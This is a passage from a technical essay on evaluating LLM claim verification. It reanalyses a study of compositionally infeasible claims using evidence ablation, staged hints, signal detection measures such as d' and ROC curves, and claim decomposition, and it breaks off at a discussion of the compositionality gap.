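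The effect of truncation also depends on how the scoring program treats a missing verdict. If a missing verdict counts as an error, truncation lowers accuracy most on the claims that take longest to check. Those are probably the compositionally infeasible ones, so the result would look like the drop that Liu and colleagues found. If it counts as a rejection, truncation makes the model look strict. Liu and colleagues report temperatures but not output limits or truncation rates. Current models seldom reach the output limit on a task this short, so truncation probably explains little of the drop. The risk is greater with prompts that make the model write more, such as those that require a list of the claim's parts.

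Verma recommends testing higher reply-length limits on a separate set of practice items until almost no replies reach the limit and the score stops rising. For claim verification, it would make sense to do this for each prompt and report unfinished replies separately for each kind of claim.

### Checking that the model has the evidence

In many fact-checking systems, a search program selects the passages that the model reads, and it may miss the important one. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026), accuracy rose by 14 to 22 percentage points when retrieved passages were replaced with ones that human annotators had marked as relevant. Poor passages can even be worse than none, since on a benchmark of climate claims from social media, the language models tested were less accurate with retrieved passages than with the claim alone.

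Changes in evidence can also be mistaken for changes in ability. *What Changes When Fact-Verification Scores Improve?* (2026) examines a 9.61-point improvement in a comparison of trained verifiers. When only the evidence changed, 7.92 points of the improvement remained in one test and 9.08 in another.

Liu and colleagues avoid this problem by giving the model the source itself. But a model may not use the evidence it has, even when its verdict is correct. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) gave models fixed packets of passages for 300 real-world claims. When they removed the relevant passages and left only passages written for other claims, the models and a multi-role procedure built from them still reached a verdict on 7% to 14% of the claims. Pavlíček and colleagues do not treat all of these verdicts as errors, because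 a model may remember the answer from training.

In *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) deleted the sentences a model had cited, asked it again, and repeated this for four rounds. An ideal checker would answer that there was no longer enough information. On FEVER, a large set of claims with evidence from Wikipedia, GPT-4o-mini kept 45% of its original accuracy after one round and 22% after four. Deng and colleagues attribute such persistence to the model's memory.

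Their results on scientific claims suggest a different reason. On SciFact, GPT-4o-mini kept 37% of its accuracy after one deletion but only 1% after four. If the verdicts had come from memory, they should have survived the later deletions too. The model more likely found other sentences in the abstract that supported the same verdict, until those were deleted too.

### Changing the evidence while the claim stays the same

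Deleting evidence has another drawback for claims like the one about the trial, because the closed-world and open-world rules give different answers without the nationality line. A cleaner test replaces the line with one that changes the right answer under both rules.

In *Decodable but Not Faithful*, Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026) ran a test of this kind on FEVER. They trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on 50,000 examples with three labels: the evidence supports the claim, refutes it, or is not enough to decide. They also trained a simple classifier to predict the label from GPT-2's internal activations. They then kept each claim but replaced its evidence with evidence that had a different label.

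When the classifier used only the activations from the evidence passage, its prediction matched the new label about 46% of the time and the old one about 23%. Guessing among three labels would match each about a third of the time, so the evidence had a real but fairly weak effect. A classifier that could also use the claim matched the new label only 34% of the time and the old one 45%. On ordinary test examples, this second classifier was far more accurate than the first, at 84% against 44%. The ordinary test did not show that this higher accuracy came partly from the wording of the claims.

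One result doesn't fit this account. In a small model that Ananthula and Kumarappan trained from scratch, the classifier with access to the claim followed the new evidence 98% of the time. They attribute its high accuracy to a link between the claims' wording and the labels, but the wording did not change in this test. The classifier may have had access to the label itself, which appears in the same sequence as the evidence and the claim. A classifier attached to GPT-2 is also weak evidence about the verdicts that current models write, so the test's design is more useful than its results.

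For the Japanese trial, researchers could replace "only Japanese women are eligible" with "women of any nationality are eligible" and keep the claim that background makes no difference. If the model rejects the claim with the original line and accepts it with the new one, it has read the line and can use it. If it rejects both, it may be too strict, or it may object to something else, such as that the claim doesn't mention earlier therapy. If it accepts both, the line has no effect on its verdict. A single pair of replies can mislead, so it's better to run each version many times and compare how often the model accepts.

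Even a clear result of the last kind does not show why the line had no effect. Liu and colleagues tried to narrow down the cause by supplying more of the reasoning, one stage at a time.

### Supplying the facts in stages

Their experiment uses the graphs from which GPT-5-mini had built the false claims, evidently in their original form, before it corrupted a node. Eight models judged compositionally infeasible claims under four conditions:

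| Condition | What the model receives | Clinical text (NLI4CT) | Tables (SCITAB) | Charts (SciVer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No graph | The claim and its source | Baseline | Baseline | Baseline |
| Observations only | Also five literal facts | No clear change | Slight rise | Fall |
| Observations and context | Also three statements that combine facts | Intermediate gain | Intermediate gain | Intermediate gain |
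| Full graph | Also three broader conclusions | Near the ceiling | Near the ceiling | Back to baseline |

On charts, context presumably improved accuracy relative to observations alone, since even the full graph only returned accuracy to its starting level. Liu and colleagues suggest that verbal descriptions interfere with reading the image.

They infer that the main difficulty is combining facts, not finding them, because giving models the facts does not help consistently. Models do improve when given the combinations, so they conclude that models can follow such reasoning when someone else has done it but "cannot perform the compositional inference step themselves".

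The argument is strongest against missed evidence as an explanation for failures on clinical text. For the Japanese trial, one of the five observations is that only Japanese women are eligible. A model that still accepts the false claim was given that fact in a short list, so the length of the trial report is unlikely to explain the error. But salient-constraint checking would produce the same failure. A model that stops once it has verified the tumour criterion will ignore the nationality requirement whether it appears in a list of five facts or in a long report.

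The case is weaker for charts, because the observations may not include the facts needed to refute the false claim. Liu and colleagues ask GPT-5-mini for observations "related to or directly supporting the claim", meaning the true claim that is later changed into the false one. In the chart example, the only two accuracy values among the observations come from noise level 3, so they can't refute the false claim about most of the other levels.

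The model still has the chart, but the observations direct it to the one comparison that makes the false claim look right. This could be why accuracy on charts fell. If other chart graphs are like this one, the lack of improvement does not show that models already had the facts they needed.

### What the later stages give away

Liu and colleagues say that context nodes supply relationships between facts but not the final conclusion. Their worked examples seem to conflict with this. According to one context node, eligibility for the Japanese trial was restricted to Japanese women with primary invasive breast cancer, which contradicts the false claim. In the table example, the context node says that the highest score was achieved by one TVmax configuration, "not by every TVmax configuration", while in the false version TVmax wins in every setting. According to a context node for the chart,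 the result at level 3 does not establish the same relation across the full range of noise.

Three examples can't show how common this is among the 583 claims, but it is likely whenever GPT-5-mini corrupted a context node, because the original node then contradicts the false claim. The model only has to detect the conflict between two sentences.

The full graph makes the task even easier. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this when they describe the task as finding where the claim departs from a given conclusion. For text and tables, near-perfect accuracy with the graph rules out the possibility that models are generally unwilling to reject such claims, but it does not show why they failed without the graph.

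Another gap is that the experiment reports accuracy only on false claims. Several extra statements about scope and limits might make a model more likely to reject any claim, including true ones. Liu and colleagues have true claims with a compositional structure, so they could run the same four conditions on those.

Even a context node that left out the answer would both point the model to nationality and combine the facts for it. Either a strategy choice or a reasoning bottleneck could therefore explain the gain from context.

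### Separating attention from inference

Researchers could separate the two effects by naming the relevant relation without stating it, and by supplying a relation that is true but irrelevant. For the Japanese trial, the added text might be:

| Condition | Added text | If the model uses the shortcut | If it cannot combine the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant relation | The size threshold and the rule on earlier therapy together describe patients who have had no treatment | Still accepts | Still accepts |
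| Relation named | Consider how nationality affects who can enrol | Rejects | Still accepts |
| Relation stated | Only Japanese women with invasive breast cancer can enrol | Rejects | Rejects |

As a control, researchers could withhold from each graph the nodes that bear on the error. This would need almost no new material, because the irrelevant relation is close to one of the context nodes in the original graph.

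Let $R_0$ be the share of false claims that a model rejects without any added text, and let $R_{\text{irr}}$, $R_{\text{name}}$ and $R_{\text{state}}$ be the shares it rejects under the three conditions in the table. The total gain from stating the relation then has three parts:

$$R_{\text{state}} - R_0 = (R_{\text{irr}} - R_0) + (R_{\text{name}} - R_{\text{irr}}) + (R_{\text{state}} - R_{\text{name}})$$

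The first bracket measures the effect of adding any statement about the evidence, the second measures the effect of directing attention, and the third measures the effect of doing the inference for the model. If the rates were, hypothetically, 74%, 76%, 90% and 95%, the 21-point gain would split into 2, 14 and 5 points, and most of it would come from directing attention. If naming the relation raised the rate only to 78% instead of 90%, the split would be 2, 2 and 17 points, which would favour a reasoning bottleneck.

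The split is imperfect because naming the relation also spares the model from deciding which facts belong together, which some researchers would count as part of the inference. A hint about nationality may also make the model suspect an error there, so the same hint should be tested with a true claim. One such claim is that Japanese women who meet the tumour criteria can enrol if they have had no earlier therapy, while women of other nationalities cannot. If the model rejects this claim too, the hint has probably only made it more suspicious.

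The trial remains an awkward test of combining evidence, because any hint about nationality almost reveals the answer. *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026) keeps conclusions out of the evidence it supplies. It uses fact-checkers' articles, but GPT-4o-mini first removes every sentence that states or strongly implies a verdict. A similar filter for the graphs would drop any node that contradicts the false claim by itself. In the trial, it would remove both the nationality line and the context node, leaving nothing to combine.

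The chart example would pass the filter. Researchers could remove the warning about the range of noise and list the accuracy of both systems at all nine noise levels. The model would then have eighteen numbers, none of which refutes the false claim alone, without having to read them off an image. Researchers could also name the relation by asking the model to compare the gap at level 3 with the gaps at the other levels. A model that makes those comparisons and still cannot tell the true claim from the false one would be showing a reasoning bottleneck. If the model succeeds with the numbers alone, its trouble was probably with reading the chart.

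## Changing the acceptance rule and reading the result on an ROC curve

Researchers can also keep the evidence the same and change the instruction, for example by telling the model to accept only claims that the evidence fully supports. An increase in rejected false claims means little unless the model still accepts the true ones. Researchers can combine the two results using signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception and memory.

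### Separating sensitivity from readiness to accept

Two rates describe a model's verdicts. The hit rate, $H$, is the share of feasible claims it accepts, and the false-acceptance rate, $F$, is the share of infeasible claims it accepts. A model that accepts everything has $H = F = 1$, which is no better than rejecting everything, so a model should be judged by how far $H$ lies above $F$.

In the theory, a model accepts any claim whose apparent support exceeds its threshold. Feasible claims have more apparent support on average, but some infeasible claims have more than some feasible ones. Lowering the threshold therefore raises both the hit rate $H$ and the false-alarm rate $F$. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots $H$ against $F$ for every possible threshold.

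In the simplest version, support follows a bell curve for each group, and the two curves have the same spread. Sensitivity, $d'$, is the distance between their peaks in units of that spread. To calculate it, we convert each rate into a z-score, where $z(p)$ is the point on a standard bell curve with a share $p$ of the area below it. For example, $z(0.5) = 0$, $z(0.84) \approx 1$ and $z(0.16) \approx -1$. Sensitivity and the criterion, $c$, are then

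$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\frac{z(H) + z(F)}{2}$$

A model that accepts 84% of true claims and 16% of false ones has a $d'$ of 2 and a $c$ of 0. A more lenient model that accepts 93% and 31% also has a $d'$ of about 2, but its $c$ is about −0.5. A stricter one that accepts 69% and 7% has the same $d'$ and a $c$ of about +0.5. All three are on one ROC curve and differ only in their thresholds.

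Accuracy alone can hide such differences. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes two open-weight models that had to decide whether to use a software tool. Their accuracies, averaged over cases where using the tool was right and cases where it was wrong, were 0.65 and 0.64. One model rarely used the tool even when it should have, while the other used it in most cases, including many where it should not have.

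### The path that Gemini traced

Liu and colleagues gave Gemini 3.0 Flash, a Google model, five versions of the verification prompt, including the baseline. The closed-world prompt requires explicit support for every part of the claim, while the open-world prompt tells the model not to reject a claim "based on missing evidence alone". The other two combine these rules with an instruction to split the claim into parts.

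On a plot of $H$ against $F$, the five results formed a smooth curve from lenient to strict. The open-world prompts were at the lenient end, the closed-world prompts were at the strict end, and the baseline was in between. The two splitting prompts were the endpoints. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was on the same curve with only the baseline prompt, and the closed-world prompts moved Gemini towards Claude's result.

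Liu and colleagues draw two conclusions, which need separate evidence. The first is that Gemini and Sonnet differ in their default thresholds, not in their underlying reasoning ability. The second is that no prompt removes the weakness both models share. Even under the strictest prompt, Gemini rejected fewer compositionally infeasible claims than standard ones, and every prompt that increased rejections of false claims also increased rejections of true ones. They attribute the remaining weakness to a reasoning bottleneck.

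They also see the baseline's position as confirmation that salient-constraint checking is a hybrid of the two rules. This is weak support because almost any neutral prompt would fall between one that discourages rejection and one that encourages it.

A model that applies the open-world rule properly should still reject a compositionally infeasible claim, because the evidence contradicts such a claim by definition. If a prompt about missing evidence leads a model to accept these claims, the model was probably rejecting them for lack of support, without detecting the contradiction.

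Some of the extra acceptances may be correct, though. For example, the table claim about TVmax is arguably acceptable under the open-world rule. For claims like that, the prompt changes the right answer as well as the threshold, but the plot still counts a verdict that follows the prompt as an error.

### Working the numbers

Liu and colleagues do not report $d'$ or $c$. The values below come from applying the formulas to their baseline accuracies on the clinical claims of NLI4CT, so they are a new calculation and not a result from the paper. For Gemini, $H = 0.861$ and $F = 1 - 0.739 = 0.261$, which gives

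$$d' = 1.085 - (-0.640) \approx 1.73, \qquad c = -\frac{1.085 - 0.640}{2} \approx -0.22$$

With about 200 claims of each kind, sampling error is considerable. The variance of a z-score is roughly $p(1-p)/(n\,\varphi(z)^2)$, where $n$ is the number of claims and $\varphi(z)$ is the height of the standard bell curve at $z$. Adding the variances of $z(H)$ and $z(F)$ gives a 95% interval of about ±0.3 around each $d'$ and about ±0.15 around each $c$.

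| Model | True claims accepted | Compositionally infeasible claims accepted | $d'$ (95% interval) | $c$ (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 86.1% | 26.1% | 1.73 (1.44 to 2.01) | −0.22 (−0.36 to −0.08) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.7% | 13.8% | 1.79 (1.50 to 2.07) | +0.20 (0.05 to 0.34) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.3% | 26.6% | 1.19 (0.93 to 1.45) | +0.03 (−0.10 to 0.16) |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.2% | 11.3% | 2.06 (1.76 to 2.36) | +0.18 (0.03 to 0.33) |

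The numbers support the conclusion about Gemini and Sonnet fairly well. Their criteria differ by 0.42, with an interval of roughly 0.22 to 0.62. Their sensitivities differ by only 0.06, but the interval runs from about −0.3 to +0.5, so there could still be a moderate difference in ability. The other two benchmarks give similar results, with $d'$ at 1.77 for Gemini and 1.93 for Sonnet on SCITAB's tables, and 0.96 and 1.02 on SciVer's charts. Sonnet is the stricter model on all three benchmarks.

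The conclusion does not extend to every model. Liu and colleagues write in their abstract that "different models and prompting strategies" share one curve, and that the gap between model families reflects thresholds rather than reasoning ability. But GPT-4o-mini's $d'$ is 0.87 lower than GPT-5.4's, a large difference that is far outside sampling error. GPT-4o-mini's threshold is almost neutral, so making it stricter or more lenient would hardly help. GPT-5.4 may also be on a higher curve than Gemini, but the evidence is only suggestive, because the interval for their $d'$ difference of 0.33 just includes zero.

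Liu and colleagues suggest that safety training made Claude more cautious without changing its ability. This is plausible, but they did not test a model before and after such training. Other studies have compared models before and after post-training (the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant), and their results disagree. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) compared a Llama model with its instruction-tuned version on trivia questions and found similar sensitivity but different criteria, although a second measure, the area under the ROC curve, was higher for the untuned model. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) asked models whether a person or an AI had written a text, and found that post-training lowered $d'$ by 0.34 on average across six model families. The effect of post-training therefore seems to depend on the task.

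$d'$ is higher on standard infeasible claims than on the compositional claims, at 2.19 for Gemini and 2.08 for Sonnet. The difference comes entirely from $F$, because both calculations use the same true claims. It is 0.47 for Gemini, which is clearly larger than sampling error, and 0.29 for Sonnet, which is borderline.

Changing the threshold can barely improve Gemini's accuracy. With equal numbers of true and false claims, the best accuracy any threshold can give is $\Phi(d'/2)$, where $\Phi$ converts a z-score back into a share. For Gemini this is 80.6%, and its baseline accuracy is already 80.0%. A strict enough prompt could make it reject compositionally infeasible claims as often as it rejects standard ones under the baseline, but on this curve it would then accept only about 73% of true claims, down from 86%. A hospital might prefer such a prompt if accepting a false summary did much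 more harm than rejecting a true one.

### Why low sensitivity does not identify the cause

If a prompt moves a model along its ROC curve, it has changed the model's threshold. A low curve does not necessarily mean that the model is unable to reason. $d'$ measures how well the support a model finds separates true claims from false ones, which depends on both what the model checks and how competently it checks it.

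A model that looks only at the tumour criteria would have a $d'$ of zero on pairs like the true and the false claim about the Japanese trial, even if it could work out the effect of the nationality line. A model that considers nationality but cannot relate it to the claim would also have a $d'$ of zero.

The same applies to the partial failure in the data. If the hidden error has no effect on Gemini's verdict for about 17% of the compositionally infeasible claims, as estimated earlier from the accuracy table, $d'$ is about 1.7 whether Gemini skipped the decisive constraint or tried to check it and failed.

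The shape of the curve could also help show whether the hidden error has no effect on some claims or a weak effect on all of them. If it has no effect on some claims (the all-or-nothing account), those claims look as well supported as true ones, and a stricter threshold won't single them out. If it has a weak effect on every claim (the weak-effect account), a stricter threshold helps more. At a threshold where Gemini accepts 73% of true claims, the all-or-nothing account predicts that it would accept 17.5% of compositionally infeasible claims, and the weak-effect account predicts 13.4%. The difference is eight claims in 203, too few to detect reliably with a test of this size. Either pattern could also come from skipping a constraint or from failing to work it out, so the shape wouldn't distinguish between those two failures.

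The interpretation of the ROC result therefore depends on whether the stricter prompts changed the procedure. If Gemini had carried out a full check under the closed-world prompt and still stayed on the same curve, this would be evidence of a bottleneck. But the ROC plot would look the same if the prompt had only raised the threshold. Liu and colleagues added the splitting prompts to make sure the checking takes place, so the bottleneck conclusion depends mostly on those prompts.

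Laubrock gives direct evidence that a model can have the relevant information even when its answers show low sensitivity. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activations separated human from AI chat messages with a median $d'$ of 1.35. The models' own answers mostly had a $d'$ near or below zero. The post-trained Gemma 3 12B, given the same plain prompt as its base model, scored −0.81, so it judged human messages to be more AI-like than AI ones. Adding sixteen labelled examples to the prompt reliably raised $d'$ in 8 of 11 model conditions, so part of the problem was that the models misinterpreted the information they had.

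Recognising AI text is quite different from combining facts, and classifiers using word frequencies alone did as well or better, so the information was available from the wording itself. Laubrock's other main test is closer to claim verification. It used statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China". Classifiers could tell almost perfectly from every model's activations whether the statements were true, while several base models answered poorly until post-training. Nobody appears to have tried this on compositionally infeasible claims. If a model accepted such a claim but a classifier found the contradiction in its activations, that would count against a bottleneck.

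### Which true claims belong in the comparison

The drop from 2.19 to 1.73 may not be a loss of sensitivity. Both values use ordinary feasible claims for $H$, but Liu and colleagues found that models, on average, accept true compositional claims more often than ordinary ones. A fair $d'$ for compositional claims would calculate $H$ from true compositional claims.

If Gemini accepted 94% of them, its $d'$ would be $1.55 + 0.64 \approx 2.19$, the same as on standard claims. The whole drop would then come from a lower threshold for accepting claims of this kind, perhaps because they restate so much of the source that they look well supported. At 90%, $d'$ would be about 1.92, and roughly half of the drop would come from the change in threshold. These rates are hypothetical, but a rate above 86% is likely given the average, so Gemini probably loses less than 0.47 in sensitivity. Calculating this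 for each model from the existing results would be easy and would help show whether any of the drop is left for a bottleneck to explain.

Psychologists have debated the same question about people. In studies of belief bias, participants judge whether a conclusion follows logically from premises, and they accept believable conclusions more readily. The gap between how often they accept valid and invalid arguments is also usually smaller when the conclusion is believable, and for decades most researchers took this to mean that people reason worse about conclusions they believe. Dube, Rotello and Heit argued in 2010 that this inference depended on subtracting raw percentages. Suppose people accept 50% of valid and 16% of invalid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, and 93% and 69% of those with believable ones. The gap shrinks from 34 points to 24, but $d'$ is about 1 in both cases, so only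 the threshold has moved. Klauer and Kellen replied that the curved ROC behind this argument came from confidence ratings, and that valid-or-invalid answers produce a straight one. They argued that belief bias is more than a threshold shift.

Researchers from both sides later worked together on *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018), which reanalysed 22 studies with 993 participants. Believability did not generally affect how well people told valid from invalid arguments, which supports Dube's side, although its effect seemed to depend on a person's reasoning ability. *Belief bias is response bias* (Stephens, Dunn and Hayes, 2019) defends the threshold account with a different signal detection model.

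The dispute matters here because language models also give binary verdicts, and five prompts are too few to show whether the underlying curve is bent or straight. If it is straight, the difference $H - F$ is a better measure than $d'$. Both measures lead to the same conclusion about Gemini and Sonnet, whose differences are 60.0 and 61.9 percentage points. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.4 remain far apart, at 44.7 and 68.9 points.

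Language models show belief bias too. In *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025), 12 of 14 models were more accurate when logic and belief agreed. Llama 3.2 3B scored 82.0% when they agreed and 35.2% when they did not, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 100% and 98.6%. This kind of gap shows that belief affected the verdicts, but not whether the models reasoned worse or only applied a different threshold.

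### How far the assumptions hold for language models

The formula for $d'$ assumes that support varies as much among true claims as among false ones. If so, plotting $z(H)$ against $z(F)$ for many thresholds should give a straight line with a slope of 1. Cacioli tested this with three small open-weight models on trivia questions, in 168,000 trials, using the probability each model gave its own answer as the measure of support. At the standard temperature, the slopes ranged from 0.54 to 0.84, so support varied more for correct answers than for wrong ones.

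With slopes below 1, as Trippas and colleagues explain, $d'$ overstates the sensitivity of a strict judge and understates that of a lenient one. That would flatter Sonnet in the comparison with Gemini. A corrected measure for a slope of $s$ is

$$d_a = \sqrt{\frac{2}{1+s^2}}\,\bigl(z(H) - s\,z(F)\bigr)$$

At a slope of 0.84, the sensitivity estimates from the clinical results are 1.76 for Gemini and 1.75 for Sonnet. At 0.52, the lowest slope that Cacioli reports, they are 1.78 and 1.59. That difference is still within sampling error, so the conclusion that the two models have similar sensitivity holds up reasonably well. Nobody knows the right slope for claim verification, where the model reads evidence instead of recalling facts. In the human reasoning data that Trippas and colleagues reanalysed, the ROC curves showed no systematic asymmetry, and the simple $d'$ was adequate.

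Another assumption is that researchers can move the threshold without changing sensitivity. Cacioli found that raising the temperature from 0.1 to 2.0 changed both. The threshold became less lenient, and the area under the ROC curve grew by 0.07 to 0.15 even though the models answered fewer questions correctly. Temperature affects which answers a model gives as well as how it judges them. In claim verification the claim stays fixed, but the reasoning trace varies with temperature, so a similar problem could arise.

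Prompts don't reliably change only the threshold either. When Cacioli told models to be conservative, the threshold moved only slightly, and in the lenient direction. Sensitivity fell by 0.11 to 0.25, and the two instruction-tuned models refused to answer 8% to 11% of the questions. Gemini's smooth path suggests that the prompts of Liu and colleagues worked much better. Even so, a prompt that improved the checking and also confused the model could leave $d'$ unchanged, and the plot would then look as if only the threshold had changed.

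A measured criterion can also include a preference for a particular word. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models answering in English leaned towards "no" whether they were asked if they agreed or if they disagreed with a statement. Dong and colleagues separated this kind of preference from the threshold by asking each question in a normal and a reversed form, so that "yes" meant acting in one and not acting in the other. In 4 of the 16 models they tested this way, apparent caution was mostly a preference for "no", while the other 12 stayed cautious after the correction. Sonnet's strictness might also include a preference for the word "infeasible". Asking whether the evidence fails to support the claim, with "yes" meaning rejection, would help check this.

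Telling a model the base rate comes closest to moving the criterion alone. Laubrock told models that either 20% or 80% of the texts were written by AI. Across 72 comparisons, the criterion moved by 1.19 on average, while $d'$ moved by 0.14 in no consistent direction. In many of those comparisons, a model gave nearly the same answer to every text, so the criterion could not move much. In the 14 comparisons without this problem, the criterion shifted reliably every time, and $d'$ did so in only three.

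This suggests a control for the closed-world prompt. Researchers could tell Gemini that 20%, 50% or 80% of the claims are false, without mentioning parts or explicit support, then draw its curve from the results and see where the closed-world prompt falls. If the point is above the curve, the instruction to check every part improved the checking, so some of the original failure was a strategy choice. If the point is on the curve, the instruction did no more than a warning about false claims would, and Gemini could have either ignored it or followed it without checking any better.

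## Making the model split the claim into parts

A model told to check everything still has to work out what "everything" includes. It may follow the closed-world prompt, find both tumour criteria in the trial report, and never treat "regardless of their geographic or ethnic background" as something to check. It may also ignore the instruction without anyone noticing, because its output is only a brief reason and a verdict. Forced decomposition requires the model to list the parts of the claim and judge each one before it gives a verdict.

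The two splitting prompts that Liu and colleagues gave Gemini have the same three steps:

1. Break the claim into the minimal subclaims required for it to hold.
2. Check each subclaim. In the closed-world version, the evidence must fully support it. In the open-world version, it fails only if the evidence explicitly contradicts it.
3. Apply the rule, which means accepting the claim only if every subclaim passes.

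As the ROC plot showed, the closed-world version made Gemini reject more claims, both true and false. Gemini was still less accurate on compositionally infeasible claims than on standard ones. Liu and colleagues attribute this gap to a reasoning bottleneck because the prompt had made the full check an explicit step.

The prompt requires a list of subclaims, a brief reason and a verdict, but not a separate verdict for each subclaim. Gemini could list three subclaims, explain only the one about tumour size, and still match the format. Liu and colleagues don't report how often Gemini's lists contained the faulty constraint or how often it judged every subclaim.

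The open-world result is also odd because Gemini became more lenient than it was with the plain open-world prompt, when splitting should have helped it find more contradictions. The wording may be responsible, since Gemini might not treat a contradiction it has to work out from two passages as "explicitly contradicted". Splitting may also have separated phrases that conflict with the evidence only when read together. In both versions, the splitting prompt moved Gemini further in the direction of the accompanying rule, which suggests that splitting mostly changed the threshold.

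### Two splits of the same claim

Whether decomposition exposes an error depends on what ends up in the list. Here are two ways to split the false claim about the Japanese trial:

| Split | Subclaims | Judgements | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the phrase about background | The trial is for HER2-positive invasive breast cancer; women with tumours over 2 cm can enrol; background does not affect eligibility | Supported; supported; contradicted | Reject |
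| Loses the phrase | The trial is for HER2-positive invasive breast cancer; the tumour must be larger than 2 cm | Supported; supported | Accept |

In the second split, the model makes every judgement correctly and applies the rule properly, but reaches the wrong verdict. It has written out salient-constraint checking as a list, which may make the verdict look more trustworthy.

A bad split can also get the true claim rejected. The full claim requires "histologically or cytologically confirmed HER2-positive invasive breast cancer", meaning that someone has examined tissue or cells. The trial's criteria use this phrase for the cancer diagnosis and mention confirmation of HER2 separately. If the model writes a subclaim that histology or cytology must confirm HER2 status, it adds a requirement that the criteria don't state, so the closed-world rule rejects the claim.

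Even if the model splits the claim perfectly, it still has some reasoning left to do. In the chart example, one part of the false claim is that the detector keeps a similar advantage at most noise levels. To check that part, the model still has to compare the curves by combining several readings. Splitting the part into nine subclaims, one for each noise level, would make the task easier but would also do some of the inference for the model.

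### Finding the step that failed

A wrong verdict after decomposition can come from a bad split, a wrong judgement of one part, or bad aggregation, meaning that the final verdict doesn't follow from the judgements. For compositionally infeasible claims, let $p_s$ be the share of splits that contain the faulty constraint, $p_j$ the share of those in which the model judges it correctly, and $p_a$ the share of those in which the model then rejects the claim. The share of claims that it rejects for the right reason is

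$$R_{\text{right}} = p_s \, p_j \, p_a$$

Suppose one model has values of 0.80, 0.95 and 0.97, and another has 0.97, 0.80 and 0.95. Both reject about 74% of the claims for the right reason. When the first model fails, it has usually left the faulty constraint off its list, so a better list would help it. When the second fails, it has usually listed the constraint but misjudged it, as a model with a reasoning bottleneck would.

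Researchers can measure each step separately:

- To score the split, they can check whether any subclaim expresses the faulty constraint. This is fairly easy with these claims, because the generation procedure records which node GPT-5-mini corrupted.
- To score the judgements, they can give the model correct subclaims one at a time and compare its answers with labels from a person.
- To score the aggregation, they can have a short program apply the rule to the model's own judgements. Any difference from the model's final verdict is an aggregation error.

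There are also general measures of split quality. *DecMetrics* (2025) scores completeness and correctness, and *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) scores how well the subclaims together cover the original sentence. Averages can mislead, since a split that keeps nine of ten constraints still fails if the missing one is false. The second paper's error analysis found a related problem in which the splitter left a complex statement whole and the system accepted it on partial evidence.

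Another way to locate the failure is to replace one step's output with the correct answer. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, did this with 399 rumours from Twitter, split into 1,169 subclaims. People labelled each subclaim and marked the relevant evidence. Qwen3-14B then judged the whole rumours, and the researchers scored it by macro F1, which weights performance on true and false claims equally.

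| What Qwen3-14B received | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| The whole claim and its evidence | 0.564 |
| Subclaims with matching evidence, no labels | 0.549 |
| Subclaims with matching evidence and Qwen's own labels | 0.596 |
| Subclaims with matching evidence and correct labels | 0.627 |

Replacing the correct labels with Qwen's own removed about half of the gain, so misjudged parts were a problem. But 0.627 is a low score for a model given the right answer for every part. Either Qwen combined the answers badly, or the rumours' labels often don't follow from those of their parts. The second is quite possible, because the rumour labels come from an older dataset, while the annotators judged the parts only from articles published around the time of the event.

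An experiment can use splits from different sources as controls, keeping the checker, evidence and aggregation rule the same. A person who doesn't know whether the claim is false writes one split, the model writes another, and a program makes a third by cutting the claim at random phrase boundaries into the same number of pieces. The random split controls for the extra writing and extra chances to reject.

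| Result on true and false claims together | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The person's split works much better than the model's | The model splits badly |
| The person's and the model's splits work equally well, and better than the random one | The splits are adequate, and remaining errors come from judging or aggregation |
| The random split works as well as the others | The content of the parts hardly matters |

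People and models may split ordinary sentences in much the same way. *Factcheck-Bench* (2023) found that people and ChatGPT produced the same number of parts for 211 of 277 sentences, with very similar wording. When the numbers differed, ChatGPT usually produced more parts. The differences might be larger for compositionally infeasible claims, because their errors often lie in a qualifier that is easy to drop.

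### How small errors add up

The closed-world rule gives a model one chance to reject a true claim for each part it lists. If it judges each of $n$ supported parts correctly with probability $p$, and its mistakes are independent, a true claim survives with probability $p^n$. With ten parts and 98% accuracy on each,

$$0.98^{10} \approx 0.82$$

so the model wrongly rejects about 18% of true claims. To keep 95% of them, it would need to judge each part correctly about 99.5% of the time. Real mistakes tend to cluster, because a model that misreads a table caption may misjudge several parts at once. More true claims then survive than the formula predicts.

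Now suppose the model catches a false part 80% of the time. With three parts per claim, it accepts 94% of true claims and 19% of claims with one false part. With ten parts, those rates fall to 82% and 17%. Finer splitting makes the model reject more claims of both kinds, although its reasoning is no better. Gemini showed this pattern under the closed-world splitting prompt, so it may have rejected some true claims because small errors accumulated across the parts.

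*DecMetrics* reports a slight fall in fact-checking performance when every part needs support, and attributes this to inessential parts that are hard to verify. A softer aggregation rule avoids some of these rejections but can accept a false claim that is padded with true details. *Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) gives each part a support score from 0 to 1, takes the harmonic mean (an average that low values pull down strongly), and accepts the claim if the result is above 0.5. Suppose the false part scores 0.2 and every other part 0.95. With three parts, the mean is 0.42 and the system rejects the claim. With five, the mean is 0.54 and the system accepts it, even though it correctly gave the false part a low score.

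### The compositionality gap

The idea of testing the parts and the whole separately became prominent in 2022, when Press and colleagues described a "compositionality gap" in OpenAI's GPT-3 models. The models could often answer two component questions but not the question that combined them. For example, a model might know who wrote a book and when that author was born, but fail when asked for the birth year of the book's author. The gap is the share of combined questions that a model gets wrong among those where it gets both components right:

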